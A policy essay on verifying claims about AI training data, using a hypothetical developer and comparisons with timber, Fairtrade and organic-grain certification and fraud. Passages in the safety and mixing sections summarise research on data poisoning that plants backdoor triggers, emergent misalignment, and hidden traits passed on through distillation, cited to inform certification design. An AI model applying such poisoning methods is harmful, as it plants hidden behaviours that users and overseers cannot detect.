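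Suppose a novelist suspects that Northmere trained a model on her book, and Northmere denies it. If she can get the model to reproduce several pages, she has strong but not quite conclusive evidence against the denial. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data, apparently by combining fragments of other texts. Failing to get the pages would tell her little, because a model may have memorised a text without producing it on request. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data, may give her another clue.

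"This item" also needs a definition. American courts have let some copyright owners inspect a developer's training data, and an inspector would probably start by searching for exact strings of words. That search would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy full of typing errors. If Northmere had deleted the novel but kept a chapter-by-chapter retelling by another model, its denial would be true if "this item" means only the novel's text, but arguably false if it includes retellings. "Used" is also ambiguous. Northmere discards most of what it crawls, so it could have downloaded the book and never trained on it. It could also have left the book out of pre-training and used it later.

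A claim of consent requires a contract that existed, covered AI training, was in force at the time, and was signed by a company that held the rights. A newspaper may own its reporters' articles but not the photographs it bought from freelancers. Consent is different from the absence of an objection. A developer that obeys robots.txt can truthfully claim that it respected opt-outs, but most owners of the sites it crawled never gave consent.

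### How much access each aim requires

Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into two levels, according to whether the developer describes its data or gives someone access to it, and split each further:

- **Level 1a, dataset information:** the size, sources and processing of the data, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material.
- **Level 1b, supply chain information:** how the developer collected the data, under what licences and consent, from which vendors and with whose labour.
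- **Level 2a, membership access:** a yes-or-no answer to whether a given document is in the data.
- **Level 2b, subset access:** some of the data itself, or the instructions that generated it.
- **Level 2c, full access:** all of the data for one or more stages of development.

Shen and colleagues then work out the least disclosure that would serve each aim people give for transparency laws. A customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only level 1a, though she has no way to check the answer. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her personal information needs level 2a, as does an illustrator protecting her copyright. An auditor judging whether the data represents the population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Existing laws on training data generally require only level 1 disclosure, and they found none that requires membership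 access. They use the term "specification gap" for this mismatch between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires.

California's AB 2013 shows how a gap can open between a disclosure law's aims and its requirements. Supporters hoped the bill would help with informed purchasing, bias, privacy and copyright. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and vague definitions, legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give general ranges for the number of data points. The bill's aims stayed much the same. Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers choose a clear objective and require the disclosures that serve it. They also warn that a well-specified law may still fail if nobody enforces it or if the information changes nobody's behaviour.

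The mapping is useful to anyone designing an attestation, but it gives only the minimum disclosure for each aim. A Northmere search page where authors could look up their books would satisfy level 2a, but a "no" result would be only as reliable as the page's index. Someone would have to check that index against the actual training data.

### Why completeness is harder to verify than use

Shen and colleagues use two terms from statistics to separate the ways a disclosure can be wrong. Precision concerns whether the developer trained on the data it disclosed, and recall concerns whether it disclosed all the data it trained on. A tester can investigate precision by comparing how well the model predicts the disclosed text with how well it predicts similar text from elsewhere, since models tend to predict their own training data better. Recall is harder to test because she would have to guess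 what is missing.

An auditor inside the company can do better by sampling. Suppose Northmere left a pirated library of 50 billion tokens off its list of sources. The library would make up 0.25% of the 20 trillion tokens the model processed. If the auditor draws *n* passages of equal length at random from the training run, the chance that none comes from the library is 0.9975^*n*. With 1,200 passages, that chance is about 5%, so the auditor would very probably find the library with a few weeks of work. A single novel of 100,000 words, processed once, is much harder to find. It makes up less than one part in 100 million of the run, and the auditor would need about 450 million passages to have the same chance of finding it.

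Sampling also depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. First, the auditor must draw passages from the data the model actually processed. If Northmere handed over a folder labelled "training data" and left the library out of it, she would not discover the omission however many passages she checked. Second, she must be able to tell where each passage came from, which is difficult because a page of a pirated novel may look just like one that somebody posted on a crawled website.

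A scheme should be wary of asking developers to state without qualification that their list of data sources is complete. An auditor with access to the training run could use a manageable sample to test a weaker claim, such as "The list includes every source that supplied more than 0.1% of the tokens processed."

### Fairly Trained's consent standard

One organisation already certifies claims of consent. Ed Newton-Rex left the AI company Stability AI in November 2023 because it trained on copyrighted work without permission, and launched the non-profit Fairly Trained two months later. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every piece of a model's training data must meet at least one of four conditions:

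- a party with the necessary rights supplied it for training under a contract
- it is available under a suitable open licence
- it is in the public domain worldwide
- the developer fully owns it

The same rule applies to any outside model the developer builds on and to any model used to generate its synthetic data. The developer must also check that its suppliers hold the rights they claim, and keep records of the data used in each training run. Fairly Trained does not certify models that rely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

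Northmere would not come close to qualifying. Its 4 trillion licensed tokens might pass. Some of its 12 trillion crawled tokens are presumably in the public domain or under open licences, but most are not. The 3 trillion synthetic tokens fail because the model that generated them was trained on crawled pages. The user data is also doubtful, since a user who pastes in a magazine article has no right to license it.

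Fairly Trained words this standard strictly but does little to check compliance. Applicants answer written questions about their data and internal processes, and Fairly Trained may ask for more information. In an early 2024 interview in Scientific American, *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex called the process largely "trust-based" and said that his organisation did not inspect companies' systems. He thought this was adequate for now because companies that trained without licences were fairly open about it. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it weakens as more companies advertise their ethics and so have more to gain from a false claim.

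Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate every year and can withdraw it if new information emerges, but it expects companies to report any changes in their practices between reviews. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year, which would hardly cover an inspection of a dataset like Northmere's.

Fairly Trained launched in January 2024 with nine certified companies. Newton-Rex told Scientific American that he knew of no large language model that could qualify, but in March Fairly Trained certified one, KL3M, from 273 Ventures. In December 2025 its list of certified models had 13 entries. KL3M was still the only language model, and the other twelve dealt with music, sound or voice. The image company Bria, certified at the launch, was no longer on the list. Fairly Trained gave no reason, and a company can leave by not renewing.

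A certificate can also cover less than a customer assumes. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that an image generator, for example, may combine three models trained on different data. Since August 2024, companies that certify individual models have had to tell users which parts of the system are and are not certified, according to RightsTech's *'Fairly Trained' debuts tougher standards for ethical AI certification* (2024).

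Some creators disagree with Fairly Trained about whose consent should count. Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a record label or stock image library without asking whether the musicians or photographers agreed. The standard also does not cover payment or credit; its reasoning is that rightsholders who can refuse consent can bargain for both. That applies better to a record label than to a musician whose old contract lets the label decide. Fairly Trained acknowledges the disagreement and presents its certificate as a way to distinguish companies that license training data from those that scrape it and claim fair use.

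Boucher, a blogger who supports giving artists more control, objects that the label confuses consent with legality. Fair use is not infringement, so a model trained without permission may still be lawful. Boucher cites a news headline that described the certified models as ones "that don't violate copyright", which implied that uncertified models do. This criticism is sound, but Boucher's view that American law plainly permitted such training now looks too confident. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that one AI company's copying to build its training data was not fair use (Music Business Worldwide, 2026, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*). Other cases continue, including one that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI, in which the music industry has filed a brief (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal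 battle with newspapers*).

This uncertainty is a good reason to attest to consent instead of legality. No later judgment will change whether Northmere held a licence on a given day. If Northmere had claimed that all its data was "lawfully obtained", whether the claim was true could depend on the next appeal.

### Claims that the data is safe

Developers also filter training data to make models safer, but the result is hard to certify as "safe data" because people disagree about what such data would exclude. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) point out in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that a model may need to see racist text to recognise and counter it. They favour data filtering but accept that it cannot guarantee that a model will behave as intended.

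A dataset's subject matter is also a poor guide to its effects on a model. When researchers further trained GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) later reported the same effect under a range of other training conditions. An inspector who correctly classified the insecure-code dataset as "programming exercises" would have learned little about how it would change the model.

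Better screening helps somewhat. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used language models to predict which training examples would make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend. The researchers tested this on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for such data. Removing the flagged examples led to less misalignment on a multiple-choice test than the other methods tested, although an ordinary classifier did equally well on one of the four models. But Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

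A developer can therefore attest that it ran a particular filter, and an auditor can check this. A certificate for the data should not imply anything about whether the model is safe, because that requires testing the model itself.

### Claims tied to a particular file

Software security offers a more exact way of writing claims. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, are mainly concerned with companies that download a model and need to know that nobody has tampered with it. They propose that the model should arrive with signed claims, each tied to a digital fingerprint of the exact file, so that nobody can reuse the claims for a different model. Six claims concern training:

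- the datasets, with their versions or fingerprints and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and its settings
- the supporting software
- a summary of choices such as the learning rate
- the type of chips and their software
- the start and end times, with fingerprints of the logs and the finished model

Another six concern the model's release: its identity, its file format, any code embedded in it, the results of security scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions it needs to run. Before the company uses the model, a program checks the claims and admits the file, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. The paper sets out a design and a plan for testing it but has no results yet.

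The first item is the most useful for training data, because "Version 7 of this dataset, with this fingerprint, sampled at this rate" leaves far less room for argument than "a large web dataset". But the signature and fingerprint show only who made the claim and which file it is about. Northmere could sign an accurate fingerprint of a dataset it had no permission to use, and none of the twelve claims deals specifically with consent. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their scans cannot reliably detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain trigger.

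### Rewriting Northmere's claim

Suppose Northmere's website promises: "We train our models responsibly on licensed and publicly available data, with strong privacy protections." No evidence could contradict "responsibly", and "publicly available" covers almost everything on the open web, including pirated books. Northmere could replace the sentence with three claims about the model it released on 1 June 2026:

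1. "For every document in the 4 trillion tokens we record as licensed, we held a contract that permitted AI training on the day we first trained on it. Schedule A names the licensors."
2. "At every stage of training, we excluded all pages from the 3,000 websites in Schedule B. We also excluded any other document if at least 80% of its distinct five-word runs appear in one of those pages."
3. "Before training, we ran version 3.2 of our personal-information filter on every crawled document and deleted each one that scored above 0.9."

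Finding a contract that does not mention AI training, or a publisher in Schedule A that had never signed one, would refute the first claim. Northmere might prefer to show the schedule only to an auditor, since its licensors' identities are commercially sensitive. The auditor could still check the contracts, but the publishers could no longer spot a false entry.

One matching document in the training data would refute the second claim. The 80% threshold means that Northmere has not promised to exclude paraphrases or translations. A publisher who cares about those can see this from the wording and ask for a broader promise.

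In the third claim, Northmere does not promise that the data is free of personal information, because any filter misses some. To check the claim fully, an auditor would need the filter and the raw crawl. If Northmere had deleted the raw crawl to save storage, the auditor could still run the filter on the crawled documents that remained in the training data. Any document that scored above 0.9 would show that the claim was false, but she could no longer tell whether Northmere had deleted documents it should have kept.

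## Deciding how certified and other material may be mixed

Developers often train several models from one collection of data. If they hold licences for only part of it, a certification scheme needs a rule for which models they may describe as licensed. Forestry and fair-trade schemes face a similar problem, because many sawmills and chocolate factories handle both certified and ordinary material. Some schemes require them to keep the two apart, while others only require the amount sold as certified to match the amount bought as certified.

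### The five custody models

ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020) defines five custody models, which BSI (2020), the British standards body, lists in order of strength. Applied to cocoa, with the strictest first, they work like this:

| Model | Rule | What a buyer can conclude about one chocolate bar |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Certified cocoa from a single source stays separate all the way to the shop | All the cocoa came from that source |
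| Segregated | Cocoa from different certified sources may mix, but no other cocoa may enter | All the cocoa is certified |
| Controlled blending | Certified and other cocoa mix in a known proportion | A known share of the cocoa is certified |
| Mass balance | Certified and other cocoa mix, and certified sales may not exceed certified purchases | The bar may contain only certified cocoa, some or none |
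| Book and claim | Farmers sell credits for certified cocoa separately from the cocoa itself | Nothing, because the certified cocoa may have gone to another company |

Controlled blending and mass balance are easy to confuse. The Accountability Framework initiative gives the example of a factory that takes in 30 tons of certified material and 70 tons of other material, and loses nothing in processing. Under controlled blending, the factory must describe all 100 tons of output as 30% certified. Under mass balance, it may sell any 30 tons as certified, whatever they contain.

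Mass balance rules also differ in whether a company must balance its books for each batch, for each factory, or only across several factories. A company that balances by batch or by factory can still check the uncertified material as it arrives. If it balances across several factories, the certified cocoa can go to one of them while the labelled bars come from another. The initiative considers it difficult or impossible to control uncertified material at that scale.

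ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), a newer part of the standard that covers only mass balance, describes this model as suitable where stricter ones are not feasible. For instance, a chemical plant may process renewable and fossil raw materials together, so nobody can tell which output came from which input. ISO also acknowledges that companies apply mass balance in different ways, which may confuse consumers and damage the model's credibility.

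### FSC's methods and labels

Under FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification*, approved in 2021, companies can use three methods to decide what to claim about their products. Suppose a mill buys 30 tonnes of wood from FSC-certified forests and 70 tonnes of "controlled wood", meaning uncertified wood from sources that someone has checked for problems such as illegal logging. If the mill mixes the two and loses nothing in processing, the methods give quite different results:

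- Under the transfer method, the whole output takes the lowest claim of any input. The mill can sell 100 tonnes as controlled wood, which has no consumer label. To sell the 30 tonnes as fully certified, it would have to keep them apart.
- Under the percentage method, the mill can write "FSC Mix 30%" on the invoices for all 100 tonnes. It can't put a label on them, because a Mix percentage must be at least 70% to qualify for one.
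- Under the credit method, the mill adds 30 tonnes to a credit account and can sell any 30 tonnes of its output with the FSC Mix label. Each sale uses up credits, and the mill can sell the other 70 tonnes as controlled wood.

If half the wood became sawdust, the mill would have credits for only 15 tonnes of planks.

Shoppers see one of three FSC labels. FSC 100% means that all the wood came from certified forests, and companies cannot use credits to earn it. FSC Mix covers blends of certified wood with controlled wood or recycled material. FSC Recycled covers products made from reclaimed material. A Mix product sold on credit may contain very little certified wood, but the rest must at least have met the rules for controlled wood. The Accountability Framework initiative calls this "controlled mass balance" and notes that few schemes besides FSC offer it. *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?*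 (2025) explains that ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, added the category when it revised its guidance.

FSC limits how companies can use credits. Unused credits expire after 24 months, and companies must keep a separate account for each group of similar products. When furniture combines materials of different quality, no more than 30% of the product can be higher-quality controlled wood. Otherwise a company could earn the label for a table made mostly of uncertified hardwood by adding some cheap certified chipboard.

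Under the 2021 standard, factories with a common owner can share a credit account only if they are all in the same country or all in the eurozone. A proposed replacement, FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2026), drops the location condition and excludes any site in a region or supply chain that FSC considers high-risk, not counting labour risks. The final public consultation closed in June 2026, according to FSC's *Consultation open on revised chain of custody standards* (2026). The change makes sense, because a shared account does the most damage when nobody knows much about the uncertified wood.

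Mixing rules can fail even when every supplier has some kind of certificate. After a British consumer group raised doubts about bamboo toilet paper, investigators found a few products labelled as 100% bamboo from certified forests that also contained eucalyptus pulp, according to Timberbiz's *Bamboo toilet paper not up to scratch*. That pulp was FSC Mix. FSC's *Supply Chain Integrity* calls selling a Mix product as FSC 100% an "inaccurate claim" and reserves "false claim" for products that do not qualify for any FSC claim.

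### Why Fairtrade allows mass balance

Companies must keep Fairtrade coffee, bananas and flowers separate from other produce all the way to the shop. For cocoa, cane sugar, tea and fruit juice, Fairtrade (2025) lets traders use mass balance instead, because it believes strict separation would reduce the benefit to producers.

A sugar mill may take cane from hundreds of farms, only some of them in a Fairtrade cooperative. To keep the cooperative's sugar separate, the mill would have to build a second production line or stop and clean the first. If the cooperative's crop is small, the mill will probably refuse, and the farmers will have to sell their cane as ordinary cane. Under mass balance, the mill can process all the cane together, and the cooperative still receives the Fairtrade price and premium on the quantity that buyers order. Fairtrade credits mass balance with opening its market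 to thousands of farmers, but it doesn't estimate how many of them would have lost sales if their crops had to be kept separate.

Traders who use mass balance must buy the Fairtrade ingredients before they sell the finished product, and must allow for losses in processing. The ingredients they buy must be of the same kind and quality as those they use, so a company cannot buy cheap Fairtrade beans to cover chocolate made from expensive ones. The Fairtrade ingredients must normally go to the factory that makes the labelled product, but cocoa and sugar companies can get permission to match Fairtrade purchases to sales across a group of sites.

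Critics say the label can mislead shoppers. An opinion piece in FoodBev, a trade publication, complains that a big-brand chocolate bar with the Fairtrade label might contain no Fairtrade ingredients. Consumer NZ makes the same point about the Rainforest Alliance, another scheme that allows mixing. The Conversation's *Buying affordable ethical chocolate is almost impossible* adds that mixing makes it harder to trace cocoa to particular farms and so to deal with child labour, and that this difficulty could be convenient for large chocolate companies.

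Fairtrade responds to the criticism with an arrow beside its Mark, which directs shoppers to an explanation on the back of the packet. This is honest, but it only helps people who notice the arrow and turn the packet over. Companies can also sell fully traceable cocoa, though it is sometimes scarce. When stricter EU organic rules reduced the supply of traceable Fairtrade organic cocoa, Fairtrade (2026) made a temporary exception that let companies use mass-balance cocoa.

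Much of what Fairtrade promises concerns how buyers treat farmers. Mass balance suits these promises, because a farmer who received the minimum price and the premium is no worse off if her beans end up in chocolate sold without the label. It works much less well for a promise about the beans themselves, such as that no child harvested them, because the critics are right that a labelled bar may contain uncertified beans.

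The Accountability Framework initiative similarly holds that mass balance can never support a claim about a particular product, because nobody knows where all the material came from. A company that buys 10,000 tons of cocoa under controlled blending, with 30% certified to a deforestation-free standard, may report 3,000 tons as deforestation-free. If it buys under mass balance, it may report how much it bought but may not describe any of it as deforestation-free. The initiative accepts mass balance mainly as a temporary step towards better traceability. It allows longer use where buyers cannot overcome the obstacles, as with highly processed palm oil ingredients, but then expects them to invest directly in improving conditions where the crop grows.

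### Which properties of training data survive mixing

The same distinction applies to training data. A claim about payment can be based on a balance. Suppose Northmere's licensors charge 10 euros for every million tokens of their text that it processes in training. It owes them 40 million euros for 4 trillion tokens, however it divides the text among its models. An auditor can compare the bill with bank records, and "We paid licensors for a fifth of the tokens we processed this year" is true of the company regardless of which model used which article.

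Even book and claim could have a role here. The owners of millions of small websites will never negotiate a licence with Northmere, just as some small farmers can't reach a certified mill. Northmere could pay into a fund for them without tracing whose text it used, as long as it claimed only that it had paid.

A scheme could not simply copy FSC's credit accounts, though, because training does not use up data the way sawing uses up logs. It would first have to decide what a credit stands for. One sensible choice would be the use the licensor sold, such as training one model or processing the archive four times.

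Consent cannot be averaged in this way. If 99% of the authors in a dataset agreed to its use and 1% refused, Northmere can truthfully report the percentage, but the majority's agreement does not make up for using the work of those who refused. Similarly, a single copy in the pool breaks a promise to exclude a publisher's articles, however much licensed text Northmere adds.

Diluting harmful documents in a larger collection does not always make them less dangerous. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In each model's data they planted the same number of poisoned documents, meaning documents that an attacker adds to give a model a hidden behaviour. About 250 were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, although the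 largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model's data, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens.

The hidden behaviour in this experiment was fairly harmless, and frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, extended training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. But the results are a serious problem for any safety standard based on percentages. If the same number of documents also worked on a model like Northmere's, they would make up about 2 in every 100 million tokens. An auditor would need to draw about 140 million random passages to have a 95% chance of finding one from a poisoned document.

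Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that all mentioned the same name. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written without the German instruction for requests that did not mention the name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

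The researchers suggest that the ordinary lists made the link between the name and the hidden trait easier to learn, because they contained neither. In the first dataset the name was always present, so nothing linked the trait to the name in particular. More worryingly, when the model received a particular instruction, a mixture of ordinary answers and examples of cheating on tasks produced more misaligned answers than the cheating examples alone, 16% compared with 7%.

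Clarke and colleagues used small models and gave them only brief extra training. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and unrelated data tended to weaken it, so mixing will not always make matters worse. Even so, an inspector could have tested the first German dataset on its own and found nothing wrong with it. Joining two certified planks does not affect their certification, but two datasets that each pass a safety test may fail it when combined. A dataset's safety certificate should therefore lapse once a developer mixes the dataset with other data, and the developer should test the combination.

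### Synthetic data and distillation

A sheet of paper doesn't show which trees went into it. Synthetic data can hide the origin of text in a similar way, because a search for copies will probably miss a page that a model has reworded. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, can obscure origins this way on a very large scale.

In the German experiment, a case of distillation, the trait passed from teacher to student even though the number lists contained no German. Earlier research found that such transfer requires both models to start from the same base model. An auditor who only read the lists would have had no reason for concern, but with a record of which model wrote them and what instructions it had, she would have known where to look. The custody rules therefore have to cover how the developer produced synthetic text as well as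 what the text contains.

FSC's treatment of recycled material would be a bad precedent for model-generated data. For recycled wood and paper, the chain of custody starts when someone reclaims the material, and nobody has to trace it back to a forest. That makes sense for waste paper because reusing it spares trees wherever the original ones grew. But if the chain of custody for data started when a model generated it, Northmere could train a model on pirated books, have it write 4 trillion tokens, delete the books and train a new model on those tokens. It could then say that the new model had never processed a pirated book.

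Some of FSC's other rules transfer better to training data. Its draft standard does not count scraps as reclaimed material if a factory can feed them back into the process that produced them. A data scheme could refuse to treat text from Northmere's own earlier model as a new source. If a delivery mixes waste from factories and consumers, and the buyer cannot establish how much there is of each, FSC requires the buyer to record the whole delivery as factory waste, which counts for less under the labelling rules for recycled wood. A data scheme could likewise treat text from another company's model as unlicensed unless that company supplied evidence about its training data.

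For claims of consent, the best rule is probably the one in FSC's transfer method, where the output takes the lowest claim of any input. The inputs to a synthetic document include any documents in the prompt and the training data of the model that wrote it. Fairly Trained already requires models that generate synthetic data to meet its consent standard. Northmere would have to record the exact version of the generating model, the prompts and any source documents. Its synthetic tokens would also fail under this rule, even if every prompt contained only licensed articles.

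Developers would object that this disqualifies nearly all synthetic text, since almost every capable language model has trained on crawled pages. They might add that a worked solution to an algebra problem takes almost nothing from any particular author. This is a reasonable argument against counting such text as copied, but it does not show that the people whose writing trained the model agreed to anything. For claims about the data's composition, a scheme could avoid the dispute by having developers report synthetic text as a separate category, as Northmere does with its 15%.

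Many crawled pages now contain text that people produced with chatbots, and Northmere can't find out which model wrote it. The rule can therefore reasonably cover only text that a developer generated, bought or commissioned, and the developer should say so.

### Northmere's two models

Suppose Northmere splits its 20 trillion tokens between two models instead of training one, with 4 trillion going to a small model and 16 trillion to a large one. Both sets of tokens are drawn at random from the same pool, 20% of which is licensed, so the small model processes about 0.8 trillion licensed tokens and the large one about 3.2 trillion.

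Under a simple credit rule, Northmere would have 4 trillion tokens of credit, exactly enough to cover the small model. It could advertise that model as "trained entirely on licensed data" and make no claim about the large one. Its accounts would balance and its licensors would be paid, but 80% of the small model's training data would be unlicensed. A company that chose the small model to avoid using unlicensed work would be worse informed than if the model had no label.

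| Custody rule | Claim for the small model | Claim for the large model | True licensed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation | 100% licensed | None | 100% small, 0% large |
| Controlled blending | 20% licensed | 20% licensed | 20% in both |
| Mass balance with credits | 100% licensed | None | 20% in both |

In the segregation row, Northmere would train the small model only on the 4 trillion licensed tokens and the large model on everything else.

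FSC's rules would not allow the "100%" claim, because credits can earn only the Mix label. They would also require the unlicensed 80% to meet a minimum standard, as controlled wood does. An equivalent standard for data might exclude known pirate libraries and sites whose owners had opted out. Under that standard, Northmere could put a Mix label on the small model, but many customers would take it to mean that most of the data was licensed. Under the percentage method, neither model would earn a label, since 20% is far below FSC's threshold of 70%.

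The practical case for mass balance is also weaker for data than for sugar. To keep licensed text separate, Northmere needs a reliable source label on every document and software that filters by it, which costs much less than a second production line. The labels must stay attached throughout processing, including when duplicates are removed. Controlled blending is even easier, because developers already set the proportions of their training mix, and a random sample of trillions of tokens will match those proportions closely.

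The greater drawback of segregation is that a small model trained only on licensed text would miss most of what the open web covers, and might be noticeably worse. If Northmere finds this unacceptable, it should claim 20% for both models.

A scheme could therefore let developers keep a company-wide balance for payments. But it could require controlled blending for any claim about a model's licensed share, and segregation for any claim that all the data was licensed or that a publisher's work was left out. Segregation would have to cover synthetic data too, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. If Northmere's large model generated even a small part of the small model's training text, the small model would no longer qualify as wholly licensed.

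## Catching false labels by reconciling quantities

A company cannot honestly sell more certified goods than its certified inputs would yield, whichever mixing rule a scheme adopts. An auditor can therefore look for false labels by comparing quantities, without testing the goods. The arithmetic is simple, but for years certification schemes either skipped it or did it for one company at a time, and some very large frauds went undetected.

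### Grain sold behind real certificates

Randy Constant, a farmer from Chillicothe, Missouri, had certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska. From 2010 to 2017, he told customers that the grain he sold had been grown organically on those fields. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), he sold more than 11.5 million bushels for at least $142 million, and over 90% of the grain was not organic.

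The grain Constant sold as organic included ordinary grain that he bought from other growers and passed off as his own, grain from certified fields that he had sprayed with chemicals organic rules prohibit, and mixtures of organic and non-organic grain. Many of the sales went through Jericho Solutions, a brokerage he owned in Iowa. He paid more than $10 million to three Nebraska farmers who knew he was selling their grain as organic. Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle, so the fraud also affected meat sold as organic.

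By 2016 Constant's sales equalled about 7% of all the comparable organic corn grown in the United States, and 8% of the organic soybeans. His certificates were real, so a customer who asked to see one would have found nothing wrong. But an organic certificate lists the crops a farm may sell as organic without limiting the amount, so a seller with some certified fields could use their certificate to pass off any amount of other grain as organic.

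A simple calculation can expose this kind of fraud. Suppose a farm has 3,000 certified acres of corn, and organic corn in the area yields about 120 bushels an acre. The farm can grow roughly 360,000 bushels in a season. If an inspector found invoices for 1.4 million bushels, about what Constant sold in an average year, she would know that most of the grain came from elsewhere. The calculation would not catch the sprayed fields, though, because a certified field yields a believable quantity of grain whether or not the farmer has sprayed it.

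Mark Kastel, co-founder of the Cornucopia Institute, an organic industry watchdog, told the radio reporter Frank Morris that the fraud ended only when buyers tested the grain and found genetically modified material, which organic rules forbid. Kastel was an outside observer, and when prosecutors announced the sentences, they did not say how the case began. Constant received just over ten years in prison.

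Buyers can't rely on the test that reportedly exposed Constant, because it misses conventionally farmed grain that isn't genetically modified. James Wolf, a certified organic farmer in Minnesota, bought such grain from a supplier between 2013 and 2021 and resold it as organic. He made more than $19.6 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cottonwood County Farmer Pleads Guilty in $19 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme* (2023). Comparing his harvests with his sales might have caught him much sooner.

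Imported crops can also be fraudulently labeled. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) describes a 2017 investigation that found false organic labels on three shipments of corn and soybeans, each weighing between 36 and 46 million pounds (about 16,000 to 21,000 tonnes). A single shipment was therefore about half as large as Constant's sales in an average year.

### The American enforcement rule

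These cases helped persuade the department to tighten its rules. USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), which certifiers and companies had to follow from March 2024, illustrates the problem with an organic egg. The corn that feeds the hen may pass from a certified farm to an uncertified trader, through an uncertified warehouse, and on to a certified grain supplier. If an uncertified broker arranges the sale, the supplier never learns the trader's name. Certifiers had no right to inspect these uncertified companies.

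Dishonest sellers exploited this gap. In a South Dakota case, a man sold $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds between 2012 and 2018. When the department revoked the business's organic certificates, the people responsible set up new brokerage firms, which did not need certificates, and carried on.

The new rule made several changes:

- Importers, traders and some kinds of broker must now be certified.
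- Every organic shipment entering the country needs an import certificate that gives its origin, quantity and type of product.
- At each annual inspection, the inspector must carry out a mass-balance audit and trace products back to the previous certified company in the supply chain.
- Certifiers must inspect at least 5% of their clients each year without warning.
- Certifiers must also audit whole supply chains and share information with one another.

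A mass-balance audit compares what one operation bought or produced with what it used and sold. It is different from the mass balance rule for mixing, and is just as useful where mixing is forbidden. Suppose a feed mill starts the year with 200 tonnes of organic corn, buys 1,000 more and ends with 100, so it has used 1,100 tonnes. If it normally loses 5% in processing, it should have made about 1,045 tonnes of organic feed. If it sold 1,300 tonnes, the inspector will ask where the other 255 came from.

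The mill could hide the difference by inventing a purchase of 270 tonnes from a certified farm. Its own books would then balance, so the rule also requires the inspector to trace products back. If she contacts the farm or its certifier, she should learn that the sale never happened.

USDA estimated the rule's average cost at $19 million a year and its benefits at $33 million. Americans spent more than $63 billion on organic products in 2021, so the cost is about 0.03% of sales. The benefit estimate is less certain because it depends on how much fraud the rule prevents.

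USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) reports that officials noticed irregularities in the 2025 import data, the first full year collected, and found that two companies importing from China had sold products as organic without the required import certificates. The importer of plant extracts and juices could not show that its goods were organic, and the investigation led to the suspension of its supplier. The importer of frozen vegetables sent its goods back out of the country.

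Both cases involved missing documents, and neither depended on comparing quantities. But the certificates also record quantities, so officials could compare those too. If a country exported more organic soybeans than its certified farms could grow, the totals would show it even if every shipment had a certificate. The same check on American corn might have drawn attention to Constant.

### How a surplus passes every audit

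FSC has no comparable totals for most of its system. Companies can buy and sell certified wood without reporting the amounts to FSC, according to Mongabay, an environmental news site. Auditors look at each company's invoices once a year, but nobody routinely compares one company's invoices with another's.

Suppose a sawmill buys enough certified logs to make 100 tonnes of planks. It sells 100 tonnes to each of three furniture factories, with an FSC claim on every invoice, and uses uncertified wood for the other 200 tonnes. When the auditor visits, the sawmill shows only the first invoice.

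| Company | Certified wood in its records | Certified sales in its records | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | Logs for 100 tonnes of planks | 100 tonnes, to factory A | Balances |
| Factory A | 100 tonnes from the sawmill | 100 tonnes | Balances |
| Factory B | 100 tonnes from the sawmill | 100 tonnes | Balances |
| Factory C | 100 tonnes from the sawmill | 100 tonnes | Balances |

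All four companies pass their audits, although 100 tonnes of certified planks have become 300 in the factories' purchase records. The three factories may be honest, and their auditors, who may work for different certifiers, see real invoices from a company with a valid certificate. Comparing the factories' purchase records with the sawmill's sales records would immediately reveal the extra 200 tonnes.

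Some auditors may not have checked even one company's totals. Phil Guillery, FSC's director of system integrity from 2011 to 2021, says they confirmed that suppliers were certified but not that the volumes matched (Holst, in *Former FSC Integrity Director*).

### Three investigations by transaction verification

FSC addresses this problem through transaction verification. ASI, the body that accredits FSC's certifiers, picks a product and a region, collects sales and purchase records from the companies in that supply chain, and compares them. When the figures don't match, ASI asks for documents and may visit the companies.

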